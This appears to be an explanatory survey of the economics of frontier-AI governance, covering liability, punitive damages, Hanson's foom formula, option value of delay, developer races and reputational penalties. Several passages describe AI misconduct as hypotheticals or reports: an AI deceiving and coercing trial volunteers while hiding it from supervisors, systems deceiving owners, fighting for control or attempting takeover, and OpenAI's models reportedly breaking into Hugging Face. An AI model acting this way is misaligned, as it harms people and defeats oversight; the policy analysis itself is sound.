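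If companies can always pay and victims always sue, liability alone is best. If either condition fails to a moderate degree, the best policy combines liability with a minimum standard. The standard can be lower than under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are very low, liability leads no company to exceed the standard, so regulation alone determines how much care companies take. The hypothetical developer is in this position. A regulator that dealt with only a few frontier developers could also study each one separately, which would lessen the main weakness of regulation in the model.

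Shavell discusses other ways to deal with companies that cannot pay. Courts could hold lenders or parent companies liable for the businesses they support, and the threat of prison can deter people who have no more money to lose. A government could also charge a corrective tax equal to the expected harm. In the worked example, the tax would be $100 billion without the extra care and $50 billion with it. The company could afford either sum, so it would spend $20 billion on the extra care to cut its tax by $50 billion.

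However, to set the tax, the government would have to know the risk before deployment. Weil, who previously advocated carbon taxes, told AXRP that they work because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. Two AI models of equal size can differ greatly in danger, so a tax on size would treat careful and careless developers alike. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, also prefers using liability as fully as possible and taxing only the harm for which victims might not sue.

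### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes changing tort law so that developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. People use tort law to sue over most harms other than broken contracts.

Weil would start by applying strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He would extend it to training and deploying AI systems whose abilities and goals their makers cannot predict or control. He considers negligence inadequate because a victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and for some failures nobody knows of one. Courts also examine a defendant's conduct narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil notes that after a car accident they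 consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required an SUV. They would be similarly unlikely to consider whether a developer should have deployed a model at all. The accident model predicts the same gap, since negligence limits carelessness but not how much of a dangerous activity people do.

Even under strict liability, courts cannot collect more than a company owns. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases, which he calls near misses or warning shots. In these cases, the harm is small enough for the company to pay for, but the way it happened suggests that the company had risked far greater harm.

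*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Weil supposes that 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. He also supposes that the jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

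Weil's proposal extends an older rule. Shavell thinks damages above the harm done usually make companies too cautious, but he makes an exception when wrongdoers sometimes escape liability. If a company pays in only a fraction q of the cases where it should, damages equal to the harm divided by q restore the right incentive. A company that dumps waste at night and gets caught one time in ten should pay ten times the harm. After a large enough catastrophe, a developer is certain to escape most of its liability, so Weil proposes collecting the missing amount in cases where the developer can still pay. By the same reasoning, the $2 billion in his example covers the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award should be $20 billion.

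In the worked example, $8.5 trillion of the harm lies beyond the developer's assets. A 1% chance of that is $85 billion of expected harm that nobody could make the company pay. If the deployment also has a 10% chance of producing a warning case, the punitive award should be

$85 billion ÷ 10% = $850 billion

The company now expects to pay $85 billion in punitive damages and $15 billion for the catastrophe, which together equal the $100 billion of expected harm. If spending $20 billion on care halves the chance of both events, it cuts the company's expected payments by $50 billion, so the company has a reason to spend the money.

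The required award rises as warning cases become rarer. If the chance of a warning case falls below about 5.7%, the award exceeds $1.5 trillion and the company cannot pay the punitive damages either. Weil similarly argues that if 1,000 warning cases occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If only ten occur, he doubts that punitive damages would make developers reduce the most extreme risks.

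The proposal also depends on precautions against the small harm reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil told AXRP that the more they reduce it, the larger the punitive award should be. In the clinical trial, better methods of detecting deception by AI systems might protect the volunteers and also reduce the catastrophic risk. Having a nurse telephone every volunteer would protect the volunteers but do nothing about a deceptive system in another job. If courts imposed huge awards whenever a nurse's call would have prevented the harm, developers would pay for the calls, and the catastrophe would be as likely as before.

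Existing law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the US Constitution limits how far these can exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation. He expects judges to resist, since they did not adopt a similar proposal that Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky published in 1998. Legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, and Weil wants them to do so before the first case arises, because expecting liability makes companies careful. He also suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

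### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in *Foom Liability* on Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and then kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many others are, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the risk was high and cost little if it was low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, in which a system tried to hide its plans or resist its owners and failed, so companies that worked to avoid near misses would also make the disaster less likely.

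Like Weil, he would apply strict liability and add punitive damages, but he would calculate them with a fixed formula:

D = (M + H) · F^N

D is the total damages, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
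- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners.

The damages are very sensitive to F. If H and M are both $10 million and three conditions apply, the damages are $160 million when F is 2 and $540 million when F is 3. If all eight apply, they are about $5 billion and $131 billion. Lawmakers would have little evidence for choosing between these values of F.

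Hanson told Weil he wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that the formula would do this, because many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system had "sort of" improved itself. He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. His own calculation is based directly on the expected harm, but it requires estimates that are much harder to make. When Filan suggested a simpler formula that approximated Weil's, Weil said legislators could adopt one if it were good enough, but that nobody yet knew how to write it.

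Hanson would also require insurance. In *foom liability*, a blogger who at first thought his proposal amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI came to support it as a modest improvement on a ban or pause. The version the blogger supports would require the most ambitious developers to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover.

### Missing warnings, noisy juries and hidden accidents

Both proposals fail if a catastrophe comes without warning. Filan worried that a very capable AI system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, which would leave no intermediate cases to bring to court. Weil replied that some systems would attempt a takeover and fail, and that others would pursue a narrow goal without caring whether anyone caught them later. The law could also work even if no such cases ever occurred, as long as companies expected them. But Weil accepts that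 some kinds of catastrophe may have no smaller version, and that liability would then give developers too little reason to prevent them.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for Weil's argument, since it did limited damage to an identifiable victim and raised the possibility of worse harm. But it is weak evidence of how many such warnings to expect per catastrophe, and his calculation depends on that number.

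Another objection is that juries would have to guess the size of the risk. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands, and each side in a trial would hire experts whose estimates helped its case. Weil answers that the jury would have to assess only the risk that one developer took with one system, and could learn something from how that system failed. A regulator would need a similar estimate to decide how strict its rules should be, and would have to make it earlier, with less information. Weil also argues that random errors would do little harm if juries' estimates were right on average.

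The last argument is weaker for very large awards. Suppose half of all juries awarded the developer's victims nothing and the other half awarded $1.7 trillion. The average award would be the correct $850 billion, but the company could pay only $1.5 trillion of the higher award, so its average payment would be $750 billion. Random errors would therefore leave the company with too little reason to take care. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable courts also deter companies from entering markets and innovating, by making business riskier.

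Developers might also try to eliminate the warning cases without reducing the danger behind them. They could train a model to avoid the minor misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits, or settle quietly with the victims. Suppose the developer in the worked example could cut the chance of a visible warning case from 10% to 2% while the catastrophe stayed just as likely. The correct award would rise to $4.25 trillion, but the company could pay no more than $1.5 trillion, so its expected punitive damages would fall from $85 billion to $30 billion. This would save it $55 billion, more than the $50 billion it would save through real precautions.

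Weil told AXRP that he worries about developers removing the small cases without solving the larger problem. His proposal to tie awards closely to the link between the two harms would help only with cases that reach court. Shavell's rule calls for higher damages when a company hides what it did, but a company already facing the loss of everything it owns cannot pay more. Criminal penalties for concealment would be a better deterrent here because they do not depend on the company's wealth.

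### Whether tort law should lead or fill gaps

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law has an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI. Weil, who disagrees, reports that they see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce substantial regulation. They doubt that tort law can deal with very large harms or develop as fast as the technology, and they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. They also expect that some developers would irrationally press ahead despite the threat of lawsuits.

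Weil relies on punitive damages to address very large harms and on legislation to act quickly. For reckless or overconfident developers, he would add compulsory insurance, so that someone more cautious would have to agree to the deployment. He argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when a project's risks exceed its benefits. If AI also brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, he would have governments subsidise those benefits directly and still make developers pay for harm. He adds that regulation is good at enforcing known precautions, whereas a company that must pay for any accident has a reason to look for new precautions. This last argument is strong for harms that a company can pay for, but for larger harms it depends on punitive damages, and therefore on there being enough warning cases.

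The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear power companies, required them to insure up to the cap and left the public to bear any losses above it. Van der Merwe and his colleagues suggest it as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but that it removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

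If Congress did create new safety rules, Weil would want it to state explicitly that following them does not protect a company from lawsuits. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, by contrast, compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce the penalty or rule out liability when an activity is worth more to society than to the company doing it and courts make mistakes. Whether this applies to frontier AI depends on how the benefits that developers do not capture compare with the risks to outsiders, and people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe will disagree about that comparison too.

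*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) notes that liability gives companies little reason to fund safety research that their competitors could use for free, and that it rarely reaches harms such as election interference. It also would not work against a developer that pressured its rivals to rush by publishing details of its model. Companies might move to countries with weaker laws, and government officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages. Weil's main proposal still lets the developer decide whether to deploy, as long as it can obtain insurance or enough capital to cover itself. If warning cases turned out to be unlikely, he would also consider a system of advance approval, like the one for new medicines, in which a public agency would decide.

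## Economic models of irreversible harm and competing developers

Liability makes a developer pay after harm has happened, but payment can't reverse a permanent loss. If an AI model might do permanent harm, society has to consider when the developer deploys it as well as how much care the developer takes. Competition complicates the timing because, if a developer waits, a competitor may deploy first.

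### The value of waiting

The economics of irreversible decisions began with two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both concern projects, such as building on a wild landscape, that a society can postpone but never undo. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more willing to wait than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. Economists call the advantage of waiting option value.

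Suppose people would use an AI system for two periods. There is an 80% chance that it is benign and worth 10 a period, and a 20% chance that it causes a permanent loss of 60. Deploying it now is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4

A board that had to choose today between deploying and never deploying would therefore deploy. But if the board can wait one period and learn whether the system is benign, it will deploy only if it is. It gives up the first period's benefit and avoids the loss, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

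A company may choose differently. If it has only 15 in assets to lose, as in the judgment-proof problem, it expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13 from deploying now and only 8 from waiting, so it deploys now. It would wait only if it had to bear more than 40 of the 60 in harm.

Critics of delay reply that some harms appear only when people use a system. If so, the board learns nothing by waiting, and deploying afterward is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. It would therefore never deploy, and would lose the 4 it could have gained by deploying at the start.

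A pilot is a possible compromise. Suppose the board deploys the system at one-tenth scale for one period and learns whether it is harmful. A benign system earns 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. If harm is proportional to scale, a harmful system causes a loss of 6 before the board stops it, and the pilot's expected value is 7.6. If even a pilot can cause the whole loss, its expected value is −3.2. Bad medical advice from a chatbot does harm roughly in proportion to the number of users, whereas a system that could escape its developer's control might do all its damage from a pilot.

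| Choice | Value to society | Value to a company that can lose at most 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 4 | 13 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Pilot, harm grows with scale | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Pilot, whole loss possible | −3.2 | 5.8 |

The company prefers immediate deployment in every case, while society's best choice depends on how, and how reliably, people find out about the harm. A laboratory test that never raises a false alarm but misses some harmful systems has to catch two-thirds of them before waiting is better for society than deploying now. The same threshold applies to a pilot whose harm grows with scale.

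### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the case for waiting to a whole economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it has become by then, the greater the damage. Some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society starts with a belief, μ, that a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic as time passes without one:

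dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and μ is the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 5% and start μ at 20%. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. In one illustration, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

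Faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. It makes a future disaster more damaging, and it puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. The regulator would need to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but not how much damage each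 company expects to pay for.

In the model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

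Suppose, for example, that a technology brings a benefit of 10 a period and has a 30% chance of also doing 40 of damage a period. Each period on its own has an expected value of −2, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt it. But if everyone adopts it in the first period, the planner learns the truth and keeps it only if it is harmless, which is worth 7 in the second period. The total is 5, so the planner should adopt it at once. This works because the planner can withdraw a harmful technology. Gans's results for the first period are:

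| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by doing** | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| **Lab learning** | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without a chance to learn more. Gans thus agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about delaying adoption when it is irreversible and laboratories can find the harm, but they disagree about how often laboratories can find it. Gans thinks testing before release works well for products such as medicines, which behave similarly in a trial and in ordinary use, and less well if the harm depends on how people respond. For example, an AI tutor might at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, but help them later by teaching each one individually.

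Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model shows that the value of these experiments depends heavily on how informative small trials are. If the one-tenth pilot in the earlier example had only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful system, expanding after a pilot that revealed no harm would be worth about −2, much worse than deploying at full scale immediately. Small experiments are therefore best for harms common enough to show up among a few users and limited enough to stop. Testing can also cause harm itself, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

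In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. The paper finds that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. The developer can always go more slowly than the cap. A developer that does so has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and the regulator would not want to hurry it. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly favoured a fixed fee for risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

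The speed limit works even if the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or exactly what it wants, which partly answers the objection that officials lack the developer's knowledge. However, the regulator still needs to measure the scale of the technology, judge the public evidence well and enforce the limit without exception. The result also applies to a developer that is too willing to take risks, and has little bearing on cases where the regulator is too cautious.

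### Extreme risks

A loss of 60 is easy to include in a calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. Under what he called the dismal theorem, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to protect itself if extreme outcomes are not rare enough and people value their last bit of consumption highly enough.

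The expected loss can be infinite even when worse outcomes are less likely. Let welfare be −1/c, where c is consumption, so each halving of consumption makes people twice as badly off. Suppose consumption has a one-in-two chance of falling to half of today's level, a one-in-four chance of falling to a quarter, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but twice as bad, so each adds 1 to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. If consumption has a lower limit, the total is finite but depends on outcomes that nobody has ever observed. It is 20 if the limit is about a millionth of today's level and 40 if it is about a trillionth.

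The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of outcomes has to shrink slowly enough as they become more extreme, and welfare has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not spend unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks of death, and societies do not spend everything they have on preventing asteroid strikes. He also argued that society can learn about a developing danger and change course in time.

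Nordhaus's last point is more reassuring about slow harms than about an AI disaster that might take days. But a public body cannot use the dismal theorem to decide which models to block. Blocking a model that could help prevent a pandemic might also carry a small chance of an unlimited loss, and then blocking it and allowing it both look infinitely bad. Weitzman's argument is useful as a warning that a cost-benefit calculation may depend almost entirely on its assumptions about the worst cases.

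Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, dealt directly with AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). AI in his simplest model raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction every year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

g > δ · v(c)

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The ratio v(c) starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from further wealth. They should stop when it reaches 10.

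With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The ratio takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance that humanity has died out is about one in three. If people are somewhat more averse to risk, welfare has a ceiling. In Jones's next case, people already have 6 of a possible 7 units of welfare, so no amount of wealth could justify more than a 14% risk of extinction. They should stop using AI after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of extinction has reached about 4%.

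The two versions of the model use the same facts about AI and differ only in how much welfare extremely rich people would gain from becoming richer still. No society has ever had an average consumption 55 times today's. Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model assumes people do not mind risk, accept that this assumption could greatly affect the trade-off.

The ceiling matters less if AI also saves lives. Suppose people discount the future at 1% a year and face a 1% yearly risk of death, which AI would halve. The value of their remaining life would rise by a third, so they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even if extra wealth meant nothing to them. Jones likewise finds that large gains in life expectancy can justify large risks for people who would not take those risks for money.

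About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save as many people now living, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. If future generations count too, a much smaller cut would be enough. Faster progress can also lower the total risk when standing still is dangerous, as shown in work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that Gan (2026) cites in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

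How to value future generations or extreme wealth is another choice that companies lack the democratic standing to make for everyone else.

### Why competing developers race

These models all have one decision-maker, but a real developer that waits may lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a race between several teams to build the first highly advanced AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

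Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, e, which is 1 if a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster and 0 if it would be as good as winning. Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader will choose

s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is greater than e. If it were any more careful, the other team could win by taking more risk and would prefer to do so. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. A close race between hostile teams is the most dangerous kind.

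Armstrong and his colleagues also found that teams tend to take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities, since they can see exactly how much safety they have to give up to win. But in their model each team chooses only once. Real companies can watch their rivals and respond, which changes the result.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a steady speed. If either company gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies can keep to the safe pace without any government if the risk from racing is at least

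(1 − g) · (α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. If safety progresses at half of top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, this level is 0.5. Above a second level, (1 − g) · α, which is 1 here, permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, the companies may either race or hold back. Both would prefer to hold back, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

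A public body would have a different job at each level of risk. At a risk level between 0.5 and 1, it might only need to help companies trust each other, for example by verifying what each is doing. Below 0.5, the companies would rather race, and only a binding limit would stop them. "Low" risk in this model means low compared with the profits from racing. Since the companies count none of the public's losses, a risk could be too low to slow them down and still be unacceptable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that counted some of those losses would find it easier to hold back, so liability could help make a voluntary agreement stable.

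Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that can hide a new AI model until release can build a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if rivals discover new models quickly enough. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as permanent and adds doubts about whether the rival is rational. If companies trust each other too little, both continue until disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, more transparency can do harm, because a company that will quickly see its rival stop may prefer to let the rival stop first.

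*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the developers' joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Requiring all three to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, without limiting their speed, would reduce the risk only to 53.6%.

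The 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan also set how strongly developers respond to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed, and the finding that competition for the prize causes most of the extra danger depends on that choice. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model would reproduce the assumed race. The more dependable result is that a safety audit does little to slow developers if each still gains as much from being first. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

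Developers can also do more safety research without slowing down. In the companion paper, Gan models a developer that takes computing power for this research from its customers instead of from the development of new models. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise receive from its services during the 18 months. A 75% chance of catastrophe would fall to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%, without any delay to new capabilities. Competing developers would be reluctant to do this voluntarily because their customers could leave.

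Experiments on such races are still rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on their opponent's behaviour and their own position in the race. But these findings came from exploratory analysis. Players also risked losses only to themselves, so the experiment did not test how they would treat outsiders.

### The unilateralist's curse and a single public decider

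Well-meaning developers who are not racing could still deploy a dangerous system by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful system safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is

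1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With ten developers, it would be 65%. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that someone in this position should take into account that others have held back, and sometimes defer to the group even when confident of being right.

A single public decision-maker with the same 10% error rate would cut the chance that a harmful system is deployed from 41% to 10%. But if it misjudged safe systems equally often, it would block 10% of them, while five independent developers would almost never all hold back a safe one. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming a benefit of 20 from a safe system, a loss of 60 from a harmful one, and the same 80% chance that a system is safe.

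| Who can deploy | Harmful systems deployed | Safe systems blocked | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 41% | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| One public decider | 10% | 10% | 13.2 |
| A majority of five judges | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.8 |
| Five judges, only if unanimous | 0.001% | 41% | 9.4 |

The single decider does better than the five developers here only if it is nearly as good a judge as they are, wrong no more than about 17.5% of the time. If the loss were 600 instead of 60, free deployment would be worth −33, and the decider would do better even if it were wrong 10% of the time in both directions. The case for a public decider is therefore much stronger for catastrophic harm than for ordinary mistakes.

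A majority vote does best because the members' separate errors tend to cancel out, and this would work for either a public commission or a council of private experts. If all five members relied on the same test or the same report from the developer, they would make the same mistakes and be little better than one judge. Shared methods would also make the five developers less likely to err separately, which would weaken the curse.

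Wrongly refusing to deploy a system is easier to correct than wrongly deploying one that does permanent harm, because the decider can approve the system later. But if people can learn that the system is safe only by using it, the refusal also keeps them from discovering the mistake. Careful pilots could help the decider learn whether the system is safe, as long as a pilot could not cause the whole loss.

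A public decider can also control only the developers within its jurisdiction. If it has a 10% chance of approving a harmful system, and a foreign developer has an independent 10% chance of deploying an equivalent one, the chance that at least one is deployed is 19%. That is less than half of 41%, but almost twice the 10% risk from the decider's approvals alone.

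## How share prices respond when companies cause harm

In the accident model, a company that harms outsiders loses only what a court makes it pay. Real companies can lose more, because customers may leave, and lenders and suppliers may demand better terms. Supporters of market governance count on these losses to make developers careful, even about harm that never reaches a court. Economists estimate the losses from share prices, which fall as soon as investors expect a company to earn less. They define the reputational penalty as the fall in a company's value beyond fines, damages and repair costs.

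### How an event study works

An event study compares what a company's shares did when bad news came out with what they would probably have done without it. The economist first works out how the shares usually move with the whole market, and then calculates the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β · Rₘ)

R is the return on the company's shares that day and Rₘ is the return on the whole market. β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their usual return on a day when the market does not move. The expected return is α + β · Rₘ. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) estimated α and β from the 260 trading days before each announcement. They then added up the abnormal returns for the day before the announcement, the day itself and the day after.

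Suppose a bank worth £20 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day a regulator fines it, the market falls by 1% and the bank's shares fall by 4%. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%, a loss of £560 million. If the fine and compensation come to £70 million, the reputational penalty is the remaining £490 million.

That remainder includes any other costs investors expect the bank to face, such as later lawsuits or lost profits from a practice it now has to stop. Armour and colleagues tested the lost-profits explanation by comparing wrongdoing that brought in income, such as misleading customers into buying unsuitable products, with wrongdoing that did not, such as publishing important news late. The reputational penalty was no larger for the profitable kind, though the test covered only 26 cases.

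### Fraud against customers and investors

In 1993, Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, and the economist John Lott published an influential study of 132 corporate fraud cases from 1978 to 1987. When the press first reported a fraud against private parties, the company's value fell by $60.8 million on average, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff works. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only 5.5% of the fall. The rest came from lost sales and higher costs.

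Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 companies against which US authorities began enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their value as the news came out. For a company worth $100 million, that loss would break down as follows:

- about $9 million because investors corrected an inflated valuation
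- about $3 million because they expected fines and lawsuits
- about $25 million in reputational penalty.

Karpoff argued after the collapse of the energy company Enron that the value of a good reputation prevents such scandals better than tighter government regulation. These results partly support him, because the penalty for fraud is large and comes mostly from the market. But they cover only companies that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their accounts, and estimated that the authorities caught at least 40% of offenders. They called this estimate very rough, and it leaves out false accounts that nobody corrected.

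### Harm to people outside the company's business

Karpoff and Lott reached a very different result when they studied pollution. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases where the economists could find the legal costs, those costs were larger on average than the fall in share value. The reputational penalty was too small to distinguish from zero.

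Companies lost more value when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference. Investors were therefore responding mainly to what the law would cost the company. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated this result. In more recent data, it found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty.

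Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who suffers, so it helps to compare cases with different victims within one industry. Armour and colleagues did this for misconduct that British financial authorities punished between 2001 and 2011. The authorities normally announced a case only once, after they had finished investigating and set the penalty. In the United States, news of a case can come out over several years, which makes its effect on the share price harder to measure. The researchers started with 341 cases and removed those that concerned individuals or unlisted companies. They then removed those in which information had leaked early, the compensation was uncertain or other news might have moved the shares, leaving 40 cases.

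| Average, as a share of the company's value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The third-party cases included weak controls against money laundering and attempts to manipulate the market. Companies paid larger fines in these cases than in cases where they harmed customers and investors, yet their shares did not fall. The small rise in the table could easily be due to chance.

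The finding that share prices did not fall after companies harmed third parties is somewhat uncertain. It is based on only 14 cases, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true average could be a fall of about 2%. The pattern persisted when Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had removed. In the largest sample, 23 third-party cases still showed no fall, but the average fall for harm to customers and investors shrank to 1.32%. The paper's best-known result, that reputational losses are about nine times as large as fines, is an average over all 40 cases, and the ratio drops to about five when compensation is included with the fines.

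A simple explanation for why the victim matters is that customers whom a bank has cheated will trust it less, and other customers will worry that they are next. If the same bank handles a criminal's money, its services to honest customers are as good as before. Companies can lose a lot of value after harming outsiders, as BP did after its oil spill. But BP faced huge clean-up and legal costs, so the size of its fall does not prove that customers or investors punished it for the harm itself.

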